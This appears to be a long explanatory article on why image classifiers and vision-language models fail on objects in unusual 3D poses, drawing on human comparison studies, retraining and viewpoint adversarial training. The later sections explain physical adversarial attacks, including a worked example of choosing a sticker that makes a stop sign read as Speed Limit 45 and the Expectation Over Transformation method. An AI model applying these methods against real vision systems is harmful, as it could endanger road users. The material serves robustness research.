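A network that is right on 60% of turned objects and 50% of resized ones would thus be right on about 30% of objects that are both turned and resized. Alcorn's random poses varied all three angles, the distance and the position at once, so separate weaknesses would have multiplied. The newer networks had also improved, and EfficientNet-L2 still got about 75% right when all three rotations and the change of size were combined.

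### Turning a picture and turning an object

A flat rotation, like turning a photograph on a table, changes the direction of everything in the image but keeps the same parts of the object visible. Turning the object itself in three dimensions can hide its front and reveal its underside. Flat rotations are much easier to include in a test or training set because a computer can make them from any existing photograph.

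Abbas and Deny compared rotating the whole picture with rotating the object in three dimensions, and found that both lowered the accuracy of all the networks. Three-dimensional rotation was slightly harder for most of them, and hardest at about 90 degrees from upright. The Noisy Student networks, whose training had included rotated pictures, performed very well when the whole picture was rotated but still lost accuracy when the object was rotated in three dimensions. A model's score on rotated pictures is therefore a poor guide to how well it would recognize an overturned truck seen from below.

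Abbas and Deny also tested networks on pictures of real objects, using about 10,000 frames from videos that people had made by walking around things at home. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs with ImageNet's labels. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the video frames as on ImageNetV2. The videos covered a milder range of views than the renders, since someone who walks around a chair sees its back but not its underside.

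*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, reported a larger effect for CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to written descriptions. It compared how often a model recognised an object in one random orientation with how often it was right in at least one of 12, and concluded that the models were "strongly overfit to standard views". But the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much rotation reduces accuracy, because succeeding at least once in 12 tries is easier than succeeding on a single try, whatever causes the failures. A model that was right on a random 30% of pictures, regardless of pose, would succeed at least once in 12 tries about 99% of the time.

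None of this work on renders tested people. Abbas and Deny looked through EfficientNet-L2's mistakes and thought a person would have avoided some, such as calling a tank a shield or a cannon a harp, but made others, such as failing to identify a hammerhead shark whose hammer was out of sight. Both researchers then joined a group that tested volunteers to find out.

### People and models on the same pictures

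Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues gave people and image classifiers the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024, revised February 2025). They took 3D models of 51 kinds of object on ImageNet's list, choosing only objects that have a clear upright pose and look different from different sides. They rendered each object in 180 random rotations and ran EfficientNet-L2 on the pictures. For each object, they kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, and one rotated picture that it had got wrong. For six objects it had labelled all 180 rotations correctly, so the final set had 147 pictures, 96 of them rotated.

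Each picture came with two possible labels, one correct and one wrong. If EfficientNet had mislabelled the picture, the wrong label was the one it had given. Otherwise, it was usually EfficientNet's second guess.

The 24 volunteers were Finnish students with normal or corrected sight. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern of coloured squares then covered the picture for half a second, and the two labels appeared. Each volunteer saw 49 objects, each in only one pose, because seeing an object upright would have made it easier to recognise when rotated. Everyone then repeated the test with the picture and labels on screen for as long as they liked, and they took about two seconds per picture.

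The same test included five networks trained only to classify images, though not EfficientNet, and seven vision-language models. Each classifier's answer was whichever of the two labels it scored higher. Six of the vision-language models received the picture and a written question with options A and B. The seventh, SigLIP, scored how well each label matched the picture.

| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
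|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
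| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People also fail on unusual poses, but mainly when they have almost no time to look. With unlimited time, they did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, and Ollikka and colleagues attributed their few errors mostly to wrong key presses and misunderstood labels. With only 40 milliseconds to look, rotation lowered their accuracy by about 20 points, close to the level of the image classifiers. An extra tenth of a second recovered most of that loss.

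The image classifiers lost more than 30 points. The artificial look of the pictures can't have been the main reason, because the five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects rendered in the same style but turned by only 10 degrees.

Scores varied more among the vision-language models than within any other group. Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which was possible because answers outside the two options counted as wrong. The two Gemini models came within about two percentage points of people who had unlimited time. With 96 rotated pictures in the test, that gap is about two pictures, too small to show a difference between the Gemini models and people.

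### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Two observers with the same score may fail on the same pictures or on different ones. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency, an application of a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ). It starts from the share of pictures on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement would occur even if their mistakes were unrelated, simply because each is right much of the time. If the first observer is right with probability p and the second with probability q, the agreement expected by chance is

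expected = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

and kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two networks each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance, they would both be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68, and κ would be 0. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, they agree on 84, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Observers who always succeed and fail on the same pictures have a κ of 1.

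On the rotated pictures, the five image classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. For example, all five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, while most of the volunteers got it right. Most volunteers mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but the classifiers recognised it.

The low agreement between people and networks may be partly noise. Each volunteer saw only a third of the pictures, so each "person" in this comparison was three volunteers combined. Someone who sees a picture for 40 milliseconds will also sometimes miss it by blinking or looking away. Such mistakes are unrelated to the picture, so they push kappa towards zero however the other observer answers.

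The rotated pictures that EfficientNet got wrong provide firmer evidence. The other five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the pictures that EfficientNet labelled correctly and 54.2%, barely better than guessing, on those it got wrong. People's scores on the two groups did not differ significantly, with or without a time limit. An attacker could therefore use one network to find poses that are likely to fool others but that a person would not find especially difficult.

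### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the test because a neural network had failed on them, which makes the comparison unfair to networks. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared scores on only the pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on these too, while SWAG got 82%.

Ollikka's team put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, citing the earlier study by Abbas and Deny, but in that study 14.5% is the fall in accuracy for a different set of objects. If the figure is roughly right here, the five classifiers would have averaged 0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2%, or about 76%, on random poses. On this estimate, the choice of pictures accounts for 9 of the 32 percentage points between the classifiers and people.

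The two-way choice, by contrast, makes the networks look better than they are. An observer who recognises a share k of the pictures and guesses on the others will score k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 1. By this formula, the image classifiers recognised about 34% of the rotated objects and GPT-4o about 70%, compared with 98% for people with unlimited time. The formula is crude because the wrong label was one that a similar network had found plausible, so an unsure classifier would probably choose it more than half the time.

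The two labels help people too. A volunteer who couldn't have named the stretcher unaided may recognize it after reading the word. The vision-language models were also given the two labels, whereas the image classifiers weren't given the question and scored all their labels as usual. The 98.9% therefore measures how often people pick the right name out of two, and they would probably do somewhat worse if they had to name the object themselves.

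Every object was also large and fully visible on an empty background, so the human score doesn't apply to Alcorn's random poses, where many objects were distant or cropped.

Nobody outside Google can say with confidence why Gemini did so well. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may use the two labels to reconsider the picture, as people can, or that Gemini's training data included more pictures or more rotated objects. They also note that the 3D models came from a public website, so Gemini may have been trained on the test material, a problem known as contamination. Other developers could have collected the same web pages, though, so contamination would explain Gemini's lead only if Google had used more of this material than they did.

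Rewording the question changed the scores slightly. On the pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong, Gemini's score fell from 95% to 91% and GPT-4o's rose from 76% to 78%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but an effect this small could hardly explain the 35-point gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Vision-language models since 2025

All seven of those vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer tests exist, but most rotate flat pictures or measure something other than whether a model can name the object.

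In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 vision-language models on pictures in which they had moved, resized or rotated an object, or changed its surroundings. They rotated objects within the plane of the image, and there were 90 possible labels. GPT-4o correctly named 29.8% of the rotated objects, and 18 of the 21 models named fewer than 10%.

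These numbers do not show how much rotation lowers accuracy, because the published results include no score for the same objects upright. GPT-4o did about as badly when the researchers varied the position (31.5%), the size (31.9%) or the surroundings (26.7%), so something other than rotation must have made the test hard. Object size may have contributed, since accuracy fell sharply as objects shrank.

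Fan and colleagues also gave each model a robustness score, which is higher when a model's results change less as the picture changes, so a model that is always wrong can score well. Phi-3-Vision, a small model from Microsoft, got the top score of 100 for robustness to rotated objects but named 1.8% of them correctly.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) did include a baseline. Its main results cover nine downloadable models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures from the MMBench test, first with the original pictures and then with altered ones. They scored between 85.3% and 90.7% on the originals. Flipping the pictures upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, compared with only 1.6 points for heavy darkening.

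Some of that loss probably has nothing to do with recognising objects. Saxena and colleagues kept the same correct answers after flipping the pictures, but a flip can change the answer to a question about which thing is above another, and it makes writing hard to read. Swapping left and right lowered the models' scores by 6.9 points, although most objects are just as easy to recognise in a mirror. The extra loss from turning things upside down may therefore be closer to 3 points than to 10. Flipping a picture, like rotating it flat, also doesn't show the underside of an object.

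Two studies from 2026 did change the camera's real viewpoint, but for other tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models judge from pictures how far a task has progressed. Most did substantially worse when the pictures they compared came from different camera positions. GPT-5 did only modestly worse. Its error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5, but its score on a second measure, where higher is better, stayed at 89.4. A small model trained for the task fell from 84.0 to 67.8 on the second measure.

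*Lost in Space?* (2026) tested the ability to work out how the camera had moved between two pictures of the same scene. Vision-language models often did worse than guessing, and even the best did worse than SIFT, an older method that matches small details between pictures. People did better when the camera had moved through a larger angle. A model can be weak at this task and still name objects correctly, because recognising a chair from behind doesn't require working out how the camera moved.

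A limited search found no test in which the leading models of 2026 had to name 3D objects in unusual poses. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, but on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on unusual poses in 2024, so current models may well do so too. However, the Claude models in the same comparison did far worse than Gemini on rotated objects despite scoring over 90% on upright ones, so a good score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of how well a model handles unusual poses.

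Ollikka and colleagues have published their pictures and code, so anyone with access to a new model could easily repeat the test. A high score would now be harder to interpret, because the model may have trained on the published pictures. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2019 and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet photograph so that people could spot the photographs in a training set. Testers are meant to remove the border just before testing. The border only helps when the developer lets others search the training data. For most commercial models, a convincing test would need newly made objects that have never been online.

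## Why do networks fail on unusual poses, and can training repair it?

Classifiers may mislabel overturned buses because people rarely photograph them, in which case more varied training pictures should solve the problem. The fault may instead lie in how the networks are built, or in their processing every picture in a single quick pass, and then more pictures may not be enough. There is some evidence for each explanation, and more than one could be true. Attempts to fix the problem by retraining help to test them.

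### The views that photographers leave out

People usually photograph an object from an angle that makes it attractive or easy to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's photographs were biased towards such angles. If so, a network trained on far more photographs should do better, because a bigger collection will probably include more rare views.

In Abbas and Deny's comparison of 38 networks, those trained on more pictures generally lost less accuracy, which broadly fits this prediction. Whether a network learned from labels, unlabelled pictures or captions made little difference. The CLIP models did worse than their 400 million training pictures would suggest, perhaps because nobody had fine-tuned them on ImageNet's categories.

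A network also has to be large enough to benefit from a large training collection. Two versions of EfficientNet were trained by the same method on the same 300 million pictures. The one with 480 million weights did best of all 38 networks, while the one with 66 million did about as well as many networks trained on smaller collections.

These networks differ in many ways, and a larger collection contains more pictures of every kind, including ordinary views. A controlled experiment can better isolate the effect of missing views. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), Madan and colleagues left some combinations of category and viewpoint out of the training pictures. For example, a network might train on buses seen from the front and cars seen from behind, then have to recognise a car from the front.

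The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint. A single network that shared its layers between the two tasks did well on the combinations it had trained on, but two separate networks did significantly better on new combinations. Missing views therefore can't fully explain the failures, because a network's design also affects how well it handles them.

Newer models trained on very large datasets still do worse as views become less familiar. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models could mark out objects after the camera had moved. Accuracy typically fell as the new viewpoint got farther from the reference views. DINOv3 and CLIP held up better than most, and TIPS did worst. Marking out an object is a different task from naming it, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

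### Shifts and rotations

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter has the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to a wheel on the left will also respond to a wheel on the right. This helps the network recognise an object that has moved sideways, although even small shifts changed some of Inception-v3's answers.

Convolution has no similar way of handling rotation in three dimensions. A bus seen from below shows its axles instead of its windows, so a filter that responds to windows has nothing to respond to.

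Abbas and Deny tested both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The choice between them had little effect on the loss of accuracy, which suggests that convolution itself isn't the weakness. But none of the designs had a built-in way to represent an object turning in three dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show whether that would help.

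### Details and overall shape

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely on an object's details, while people rely more on its overall structure. They suspect that the classifiers took the stretcher for a matchstick because its legs look like matchsticks, whereas a person can see that the whole object is the wrong shape for a matchstick. People who took the jellyfish for a lampshade may have had time to see only its shape and colour, while the classifiers could use the pattern on its body.

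On this account, networks should fail when rotating an object hides a detail that helps identify it or reveals a misleading one, and people with little time to look should fail when the outline is ambiguous. The examples fit, but the researchers interpreted them after seeing the results. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would change an object's texture and shape independently.

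Some errors are hard to blame on texture. Abbas and Deny report that the largest EfficientNet mistook a bicycle for a unicycle in many poses. The two have similar materials and parts, and from some angles a bicycle's outline seems to have only one wheel.

Networks also use the background. When Abbas and Deny rotated an object within the picture, the weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright. The strongest networks did better if the background turned with the object, and they became more accurate when the researchers removed the background. An upright street may therefore help a weak classifier recognise an overturned truck.

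### What people do with extra time

An image classifier passes each picture through its layers once, so a hard picture gets no more processing than an easy one. People recognize rotated objects much better when they see them for 150 milliseconds instead of 40. Ollikka and colleagues consider several reasons why the extra time helps.

People may need more time to recognize unusual poses because coarse shapes and fine details reach the visual parts of the brain at different times, so a viewer has to wait for all the information to arrive. Another possible explanation is recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Previous research suggests that signals travel mostly forward for about the first 80 milliseconds. The flickering pattern that followed each picture probably disrupts the feedback, which could explain why people did badly when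 they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds. Exchanges with brain regions outside the visual system seem to begin too late to explain much of the improvement at 150 milliseconds.

If feedback helps people recognise unusual poses, adding it to a network should help the network do so too. Researchers have built networks with feedback, but Ollikka and colleagues knew of none that had been tested on unusual poses. For some objects, a single pass without feedback is enough, since EfficientNet recognised a few objects in every rotation.

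People might also imagine turning the object until it is upright. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of figures made of cubes and asked whether they were the same shape or mirror images. Response times rose in proportion to the angle between the figures, as if people were turning one of them at about 60 degrees per second. At that speed, people could turn an object less than 7 degrees in an extra 110 milliseconds. Mental rotation could therefore explain the improvement only if people kept turning the object from memory after the picture disappeared.

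### A computer model of mental rotation

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, repeated the cube-figure task in virtual reality with 19 people, excluding four for atypical behaviour. In one version, people could turn one of the figures with a thumbstick, but it vanished while turning. They made 1.05 turns on average, usually large ones, and often stopped when the figures were only aligned to within about 45 degrees. The researchers concluded that people were comparing rough descriptions of the shapes.

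They then built a model with three parts. The first converts a flat picture of a figure into a 3D grid of numbers that a program can rotate. The second translates the grid into a list of steps from cube to cube, such as up, left or back. The third compares the lists for two figures and either answers or selects a quarter or half turn. If it selects a turn, the program rotates one grid by that amount and repeats the comparison.

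The model was right 96.1% of the time on figures it had not trained on, compared with 91.1% for people without the thumbstick and 95.3% for people with it. Ordinary one-pass networks trained on the same question were nearly perfect on the training figures but performed at chance on new ones, unless the figures turned within the plane of the picture.

The comparison with one-pass networks slightly favours the full model, because it had also trained on correct cube-by-cube descriptions. To check whether those descriptions were enough, Khazoum's team removed the 3D grid and trained the second part to produce them directly from the pictures. It couldn't do so reliably, which suggests that in this task, at least, the network needed a representation it could rotate.

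Rotation mattered less. A version that compared the two lists once, without rotating anything, scored 97.0%. Rotation helped only when the researchers cut the third part to a single layer; that version scored 96.1% with rotation and 86.2% without it. A good 3D representation could therefore replace most of the extra processing, which suggests that the design of ordinary networks is a cause of their failures.

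Recognising a bus is a different problem, however, because the model compared simple figures seen from a fixed camera height and rotated only around a vertical axis. Its mistakes didn't match people's, and it couldn't explain why people take longer over a turn of 180 degrees than one of 120. Researchers also disagree about whether people use mental rotation to recognise everyday objects.

### Retraining on strange poses

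The most direct repair is to add unusual poses to the training set. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence and used 1,300 of them for training. They gave each object's renders a new label, for a total of 1,030 labels, and trained the network on the renders together with ImageNet's photographs.

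They then tested the retrained network on a million random poses of each object and on seven new 3D models from the same categories, such as a second school bus. They counted either the original ImageNet label or the new one as correct. The table gives the median error across objects.

| | Standard AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| All errors, 7 new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
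| High-confidence errors, 30 training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| High-confidence errors, 7 new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The retrained network recognised the training objects in nearly every pose but still failed on most poses of the new ones. It seems to have memorised the particular objects, because a network that had learned what school buses in general look like from below should have recognised a second bus too. All 1,300 renders of the bus showed the same 3D model, so the training data gave the network no basis for separating the features that buses share from the peculiarities of that one, such as its exact colours.

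Alcorn and colleagues point out that the set-up also allowed shortcuts. Every render had the same grey background, so the network could have learned that grey meant one of the 30 new labels. Guessing among those labels would be right about 3.3% of the time. Accuracy on the new objects rose only from 0.19% to 10.8%, and the background alone could account for as much as three points of that gain.

This experiment shows that training on many poses of a few objects isn't enough. Each category had only one 3D model for training, so the experiment can't show whether using many objects would be enough. The median is also just the result for the fourth-best of seven test objects. AlexNet is a small network from 2012, and Abbas and Deny found that size matters. Alcorn's team thought that many more 3D models might help, but knew of no public collection large and realistic enough to find out.

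### Searching for the worst viewpoints

Later researchers used more objects and chose the training views more carefully. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) built on an earlier attack called ViewFool, which doesn't need a ready-made 3D model. ViewFool uses pictures of an object from several sides to train a neural radiance field, a small network that predicts the colour and density at each point in space. A program can then draw the object from viewpoints that nobody photographed.

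ViewFool, a black-box attack, searches these viewpoints for a cluster where the classifier does badly. It describes all the bad viewpoints with a single cluster, but when Ruan's team plotted ResNet-50's loss against yaw and pitch, they found several separate regions of failure. A classifier trained against one region may improve there and still fail in the others.

Their own method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, uses several clusters and works as follows:

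1. Train a neural radiance field for each object.
2. Draw viewpoints from the current clusters, render the object from each, and measure the classifier's loss.
3. Move the clusters towards viewpoints with a high loss, while keeping them spread out.
4. Fine-tune the classifier on a mixture of these renders and ordinary pictures.
5. Repeat from step 2, because the classifier's weak spots may have changed.

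The search and the training pull in opposite directions. Write W for the classifier's weights and pᵢ for the distribution of viewpoints of object i. The method looks for

the W that minimises Σᵢ max over pᵢ of [average loss on views drawn from pᵢ + λ × entropy of pᵢ]

The entropy term measures how spread out the viewpoints are, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the search could settle on one bad viewpoint, and the classifier would learn to handle only that one.

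Ruan and colleagues also found that viewpoints that fool a network on one object tend to fool it on others in the same class, so they shared viewpoints between objects during training. They used a new collection of 1,000 3D objects in 100 categories, about ten per category, whereas Alcorn had one. They report that training significantly improved the robustness of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including on objects the networks had not seen. This supports the suspicion that Alcorn's experiment failed partly because it used too few objects, although the two experiments also chose views differently and used different networks.

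The team's longer paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), added ViewRS, a method that calculates a range of viewpoint changes within which the classifier's answer is guaranteed to stay the same. The team also released ImageNet-V+, a test set of nearly 100,000 pictures taken from viewpoints that their search had found.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applied viewpoint training to models that match pictures with text, and tested them on ImageNet-V+. It changed only a small share of each model's weights, for example 6.6 million out of 151 million. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning for three sizes of OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP.

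| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5% → 67.8% | 37.1% → 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6% → 69.7% | 44.2% → 61.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% → 77.3% | 53.2% → 69.8% |

Accuracy on unusual viewpoints rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly. The slight rise suggests that some of the gain on unusual viewpoints may have come from further training alone, but that would explain only a small part of it. For the smallest model, the accuracy gap between the two tests shrank from about 29 points to 8.

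A fixed test set can't show whether the tuned models have new weak spots. ImageNet-V+ contains viewpoints that fooled earlier classifiers, and a model could learn to handle those and still fail on others. An attacker would search for viewpoints that fool the tuned model, so a test of its resistance to attack should do the same.

### Turning the picture instead of retraining the network

Another repair gives the classifier an easier view without changing its weights. FoCAL, the method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), re-renders the object from other angles and passes a more typical view to the classifier. This resembles mental rotation in that the system does extra processing on each picture before classifying it.

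On one set of pictures, chosen because the classifier gave the correct label a low score, FoCAL raised accuracy from 5.7% to 49.5%. Almost any other view of these objects was likely to be better. A comparison method based on the 3D generator TRELLIS reached 45.9%, and turning the object at random reached 38.8%. Choosing the view well therefore accounts for only about 11 of the 44 points gained.

### Robots whose cameras move

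Similarly, a robot control program trained with the camera in one position may fail when the camera is mounted elsewhere. In *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025) retrained programs that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They showed each program the same scene from its usual camera position and from a randomly changed height and angle, and trained it to represent the two views similarly.

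With varied camera positions, the success rate of the program ETPNav rose from 49% to 64% in buildings it had trained in and from 47% to 55% in new ones. On a harder set of directions, it rose from 40% to 55% in familiar buildings and from 39% to 50% in new ones. Between half and three-quarters of the gain carried over to new buildings, whereas only about a ninth carried over to new objects in Alcorn's retraining experiment. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but in both cases the gains were larger on familiar buildings or objects.

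In *G3VLA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to give a network the camera's geometry directly. They trained a simulated robot arm on pictures from 16 camera positions, with and without information about where the camera was and how its lens projected the scene. The extra information raised success from 80.6% to 87.0% at eight new positions and from 86.1% to 89.1% at the familiar ones.

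Correct geometry seems to have caused the improvement. On a standard set of tasks, the original network succeeded 84.6% of the time, and an enlarged network with correct camera information succeeded 87.0% of the time. When the researchers trained and tested the same enlarged network with random camera information, its success rate was 83.8%. Small errors in the camera information did little harm.

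Results on real robots were mixed and came from few trials. On a task that involved moving a test tube with the camera in new positions, one program didn't improve at all, while another went from 3 successes in 12 trials (25%) to 6 in 12 (50%) at one stage of training.

These experiments support building 3D geometry into a network, but they don't solve the problem of recognizing an overturned bus. A robot can compute its own camera's position from its joints and calibration, but a car approaching a crash has to estimate the pose of the vehicle in front of it from the image.

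## How is a sticker made that fools a classifier from many angles?

Changes of pose cause trouble for attackers as well as classifiers. An attacker who alters an image file knows exactly which pixels the classifier will receive, but a passing camera may see a sticker on a road sign from any distance and angle and in any light. Some researchers therefore expected adversarial examples to fail outdoors. In 2016 and 2017, others got around this problem by computing a single pattern to fool the classifier from many views at once.

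### What a camera does to a pixel-level attack

Pixel-level attacks depend on fine patterns. When the camera moves back, neighbouring points of the pattern blend into one pixel and partly cancel out. When it moves to the side, the pattern lands on different pixels. Shade, glare and sensor noise also change the pixel values.

Printing also adds errors. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) computed patterns over whole faces that fooled a face-recognition network in every trial on image files. The patterns changed each pixel by an average of only 1.7 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Printing and scanning such patterns introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, more than 13 times as large as the average change that fooled the network.

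The attacker can't control the background either, whereas early methods altered the whole image, including the sky and trees around an object. But the part of the pattern on the background matters less than the part on the object. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested the two parts separately in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. On AlexNet, the part on the object lowered accuracy about as much as the whole pattern did. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when only the background part was used.

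Their main result was that the network's accuracy nearly returned to normal when they ran it on a selected region containing the object instead of on the whole image. This held even if the attacker had planned for one such crop, because the classifier could use a different one.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that distance and angle would protect self-driving cars. They printed stop signs with pixel-level patterns on office paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and counted how many the object detector YOLO found. At 0.5 metres, it found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the signs with one kind of pattern. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the pattern had almost no effect.

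Distance didn't always weaken the attack on YOLO. A coarser pattern, computed against a traffic-sign classifier, did more harm at 1.5 metres (7% found, against 30% of clean signs) than at half a metre (47% against 67%). Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance. A car approaching a sign sees it from many distances, so a majority vote over the video frames should override the few in which the pattern works. They asked whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

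OpenAI responded within about a week with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), which acknowledged that ordinary pixel-level attacks are fragile. In its example, Inception-v3 labelled a picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of just 1.002 broke the attack. However, OpenAI also showed a cat picture that kept fooling the network at every size its researchers had planned for.

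### Printed photographs

A year earlier, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had shown that some pixel-level attacks still work when photographed, without any special preparation. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. Markers in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the individual pictures.

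The table compares three attacks by showing Inception-v3's accuracy when each could change pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The fast method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes the picture in a single step. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps. The least-likely method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for that picture. Each row of the table comes from a different random set of 102 pictures.

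| Attack | Altered pictures, as files | Altered pictures, photographed | Clean pictures, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least-likely | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The least-likely method was the most effective attack on image files but the least effective on printed pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods, including this one, rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. At a quarter of the strength, the least-likely method barely lowered accuracy on printed pictures, from 76.8% for clean pictures to 75.8%.

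Choosing pictures on which the attack looked strongest didn't help the iterative methods. Among altered files that the classifier got wrong with a score of at least 0.8, the camera undid 60.0% of the basic iterative attacks, compared with 40.4% for random pictures. The high scores apparently came from fine adjustments that the camera lost.

Kurakin's team say that the fast method at full strength made the classifier mislabel about two-thirds of the photographed pictures, but that includes some it would have mislabelled anyway. The classifier correctly labelled 79.8% of the clean pictures and 36.4% of the attacked ones, so the attack succeeded on at least (79.8 − 36.4) / 79.8, or 54%, of the pictures it recognised when clean.

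Researchers applied simpler changes to image files to find out which part of the process undid the attacks. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and image compression were far more disruptive and could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. So weak or strong light alone seems to hinder these attacks less than loss of detail does.

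The camera pointed almost straight at the page in normal indoor light. According to the 2019 survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the method seemed to work only in such limited settings.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro, and plain attacks did worse than before. Printing destroyed even the patterns made by the fast method, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack calculated its loss from how the picture would look after being printed and photographed, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. These patterns did poorly at fooling the classifier on the original files, because the researchers had computed them for photographs of prints.

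### Averaging over many views

An attacker can search for a sticker pattern that works across a range of views. Suppose they want a classifier to label a stop sign Speed Limit 45 and have two candidate stickers. The table gives invented scores for Speed Limit 45 from four views, with the loss in brackets. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score, so it is near zero when the attack succeeds completely and grows quickly as the score approaches zero.

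| | Front | 30° to the side | 60° to the side | Far away | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker A | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.05 (3.00) | 2.25 |
| Sticker B | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.51 |

An attacker who looked only at the front view would choose A, but one who averaged the loss over the four views would choose B, which works better against a moving camera. B's score of 0.60 leaves at most 0.40 for any other label, so the classifier gives the wrong answer from all four views.

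The logarithm also makes the loss heavily penalize a complete failure from any one view. A third sticker that scored 0.99 from three views and 0.01 from the fourth would have an average score of 0.745, higher than B's, but its average loss would be 1.16, more than twice B's. A pattern can still have a low average loss and fail from at least one view.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this idea and called it Expectation Over Transformation. Write x for the original object or picture, x′ for the altered one, and t for everything that happens between it and the classifier, such as a turn, a change of size or a darker room. The method looks for

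the x′ that maximises the average over t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

The first term rewards a high score for the target label. The second penalises visible changes, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few at random, uses backpropagation to find how x′ should change for those views, and adjusts x′ slightly.

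Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to survive more kinds of change. If the range of changes is too wide, no pattern will work. For example, no pattern could survive if the transformation t replaced every pixel with a random value.

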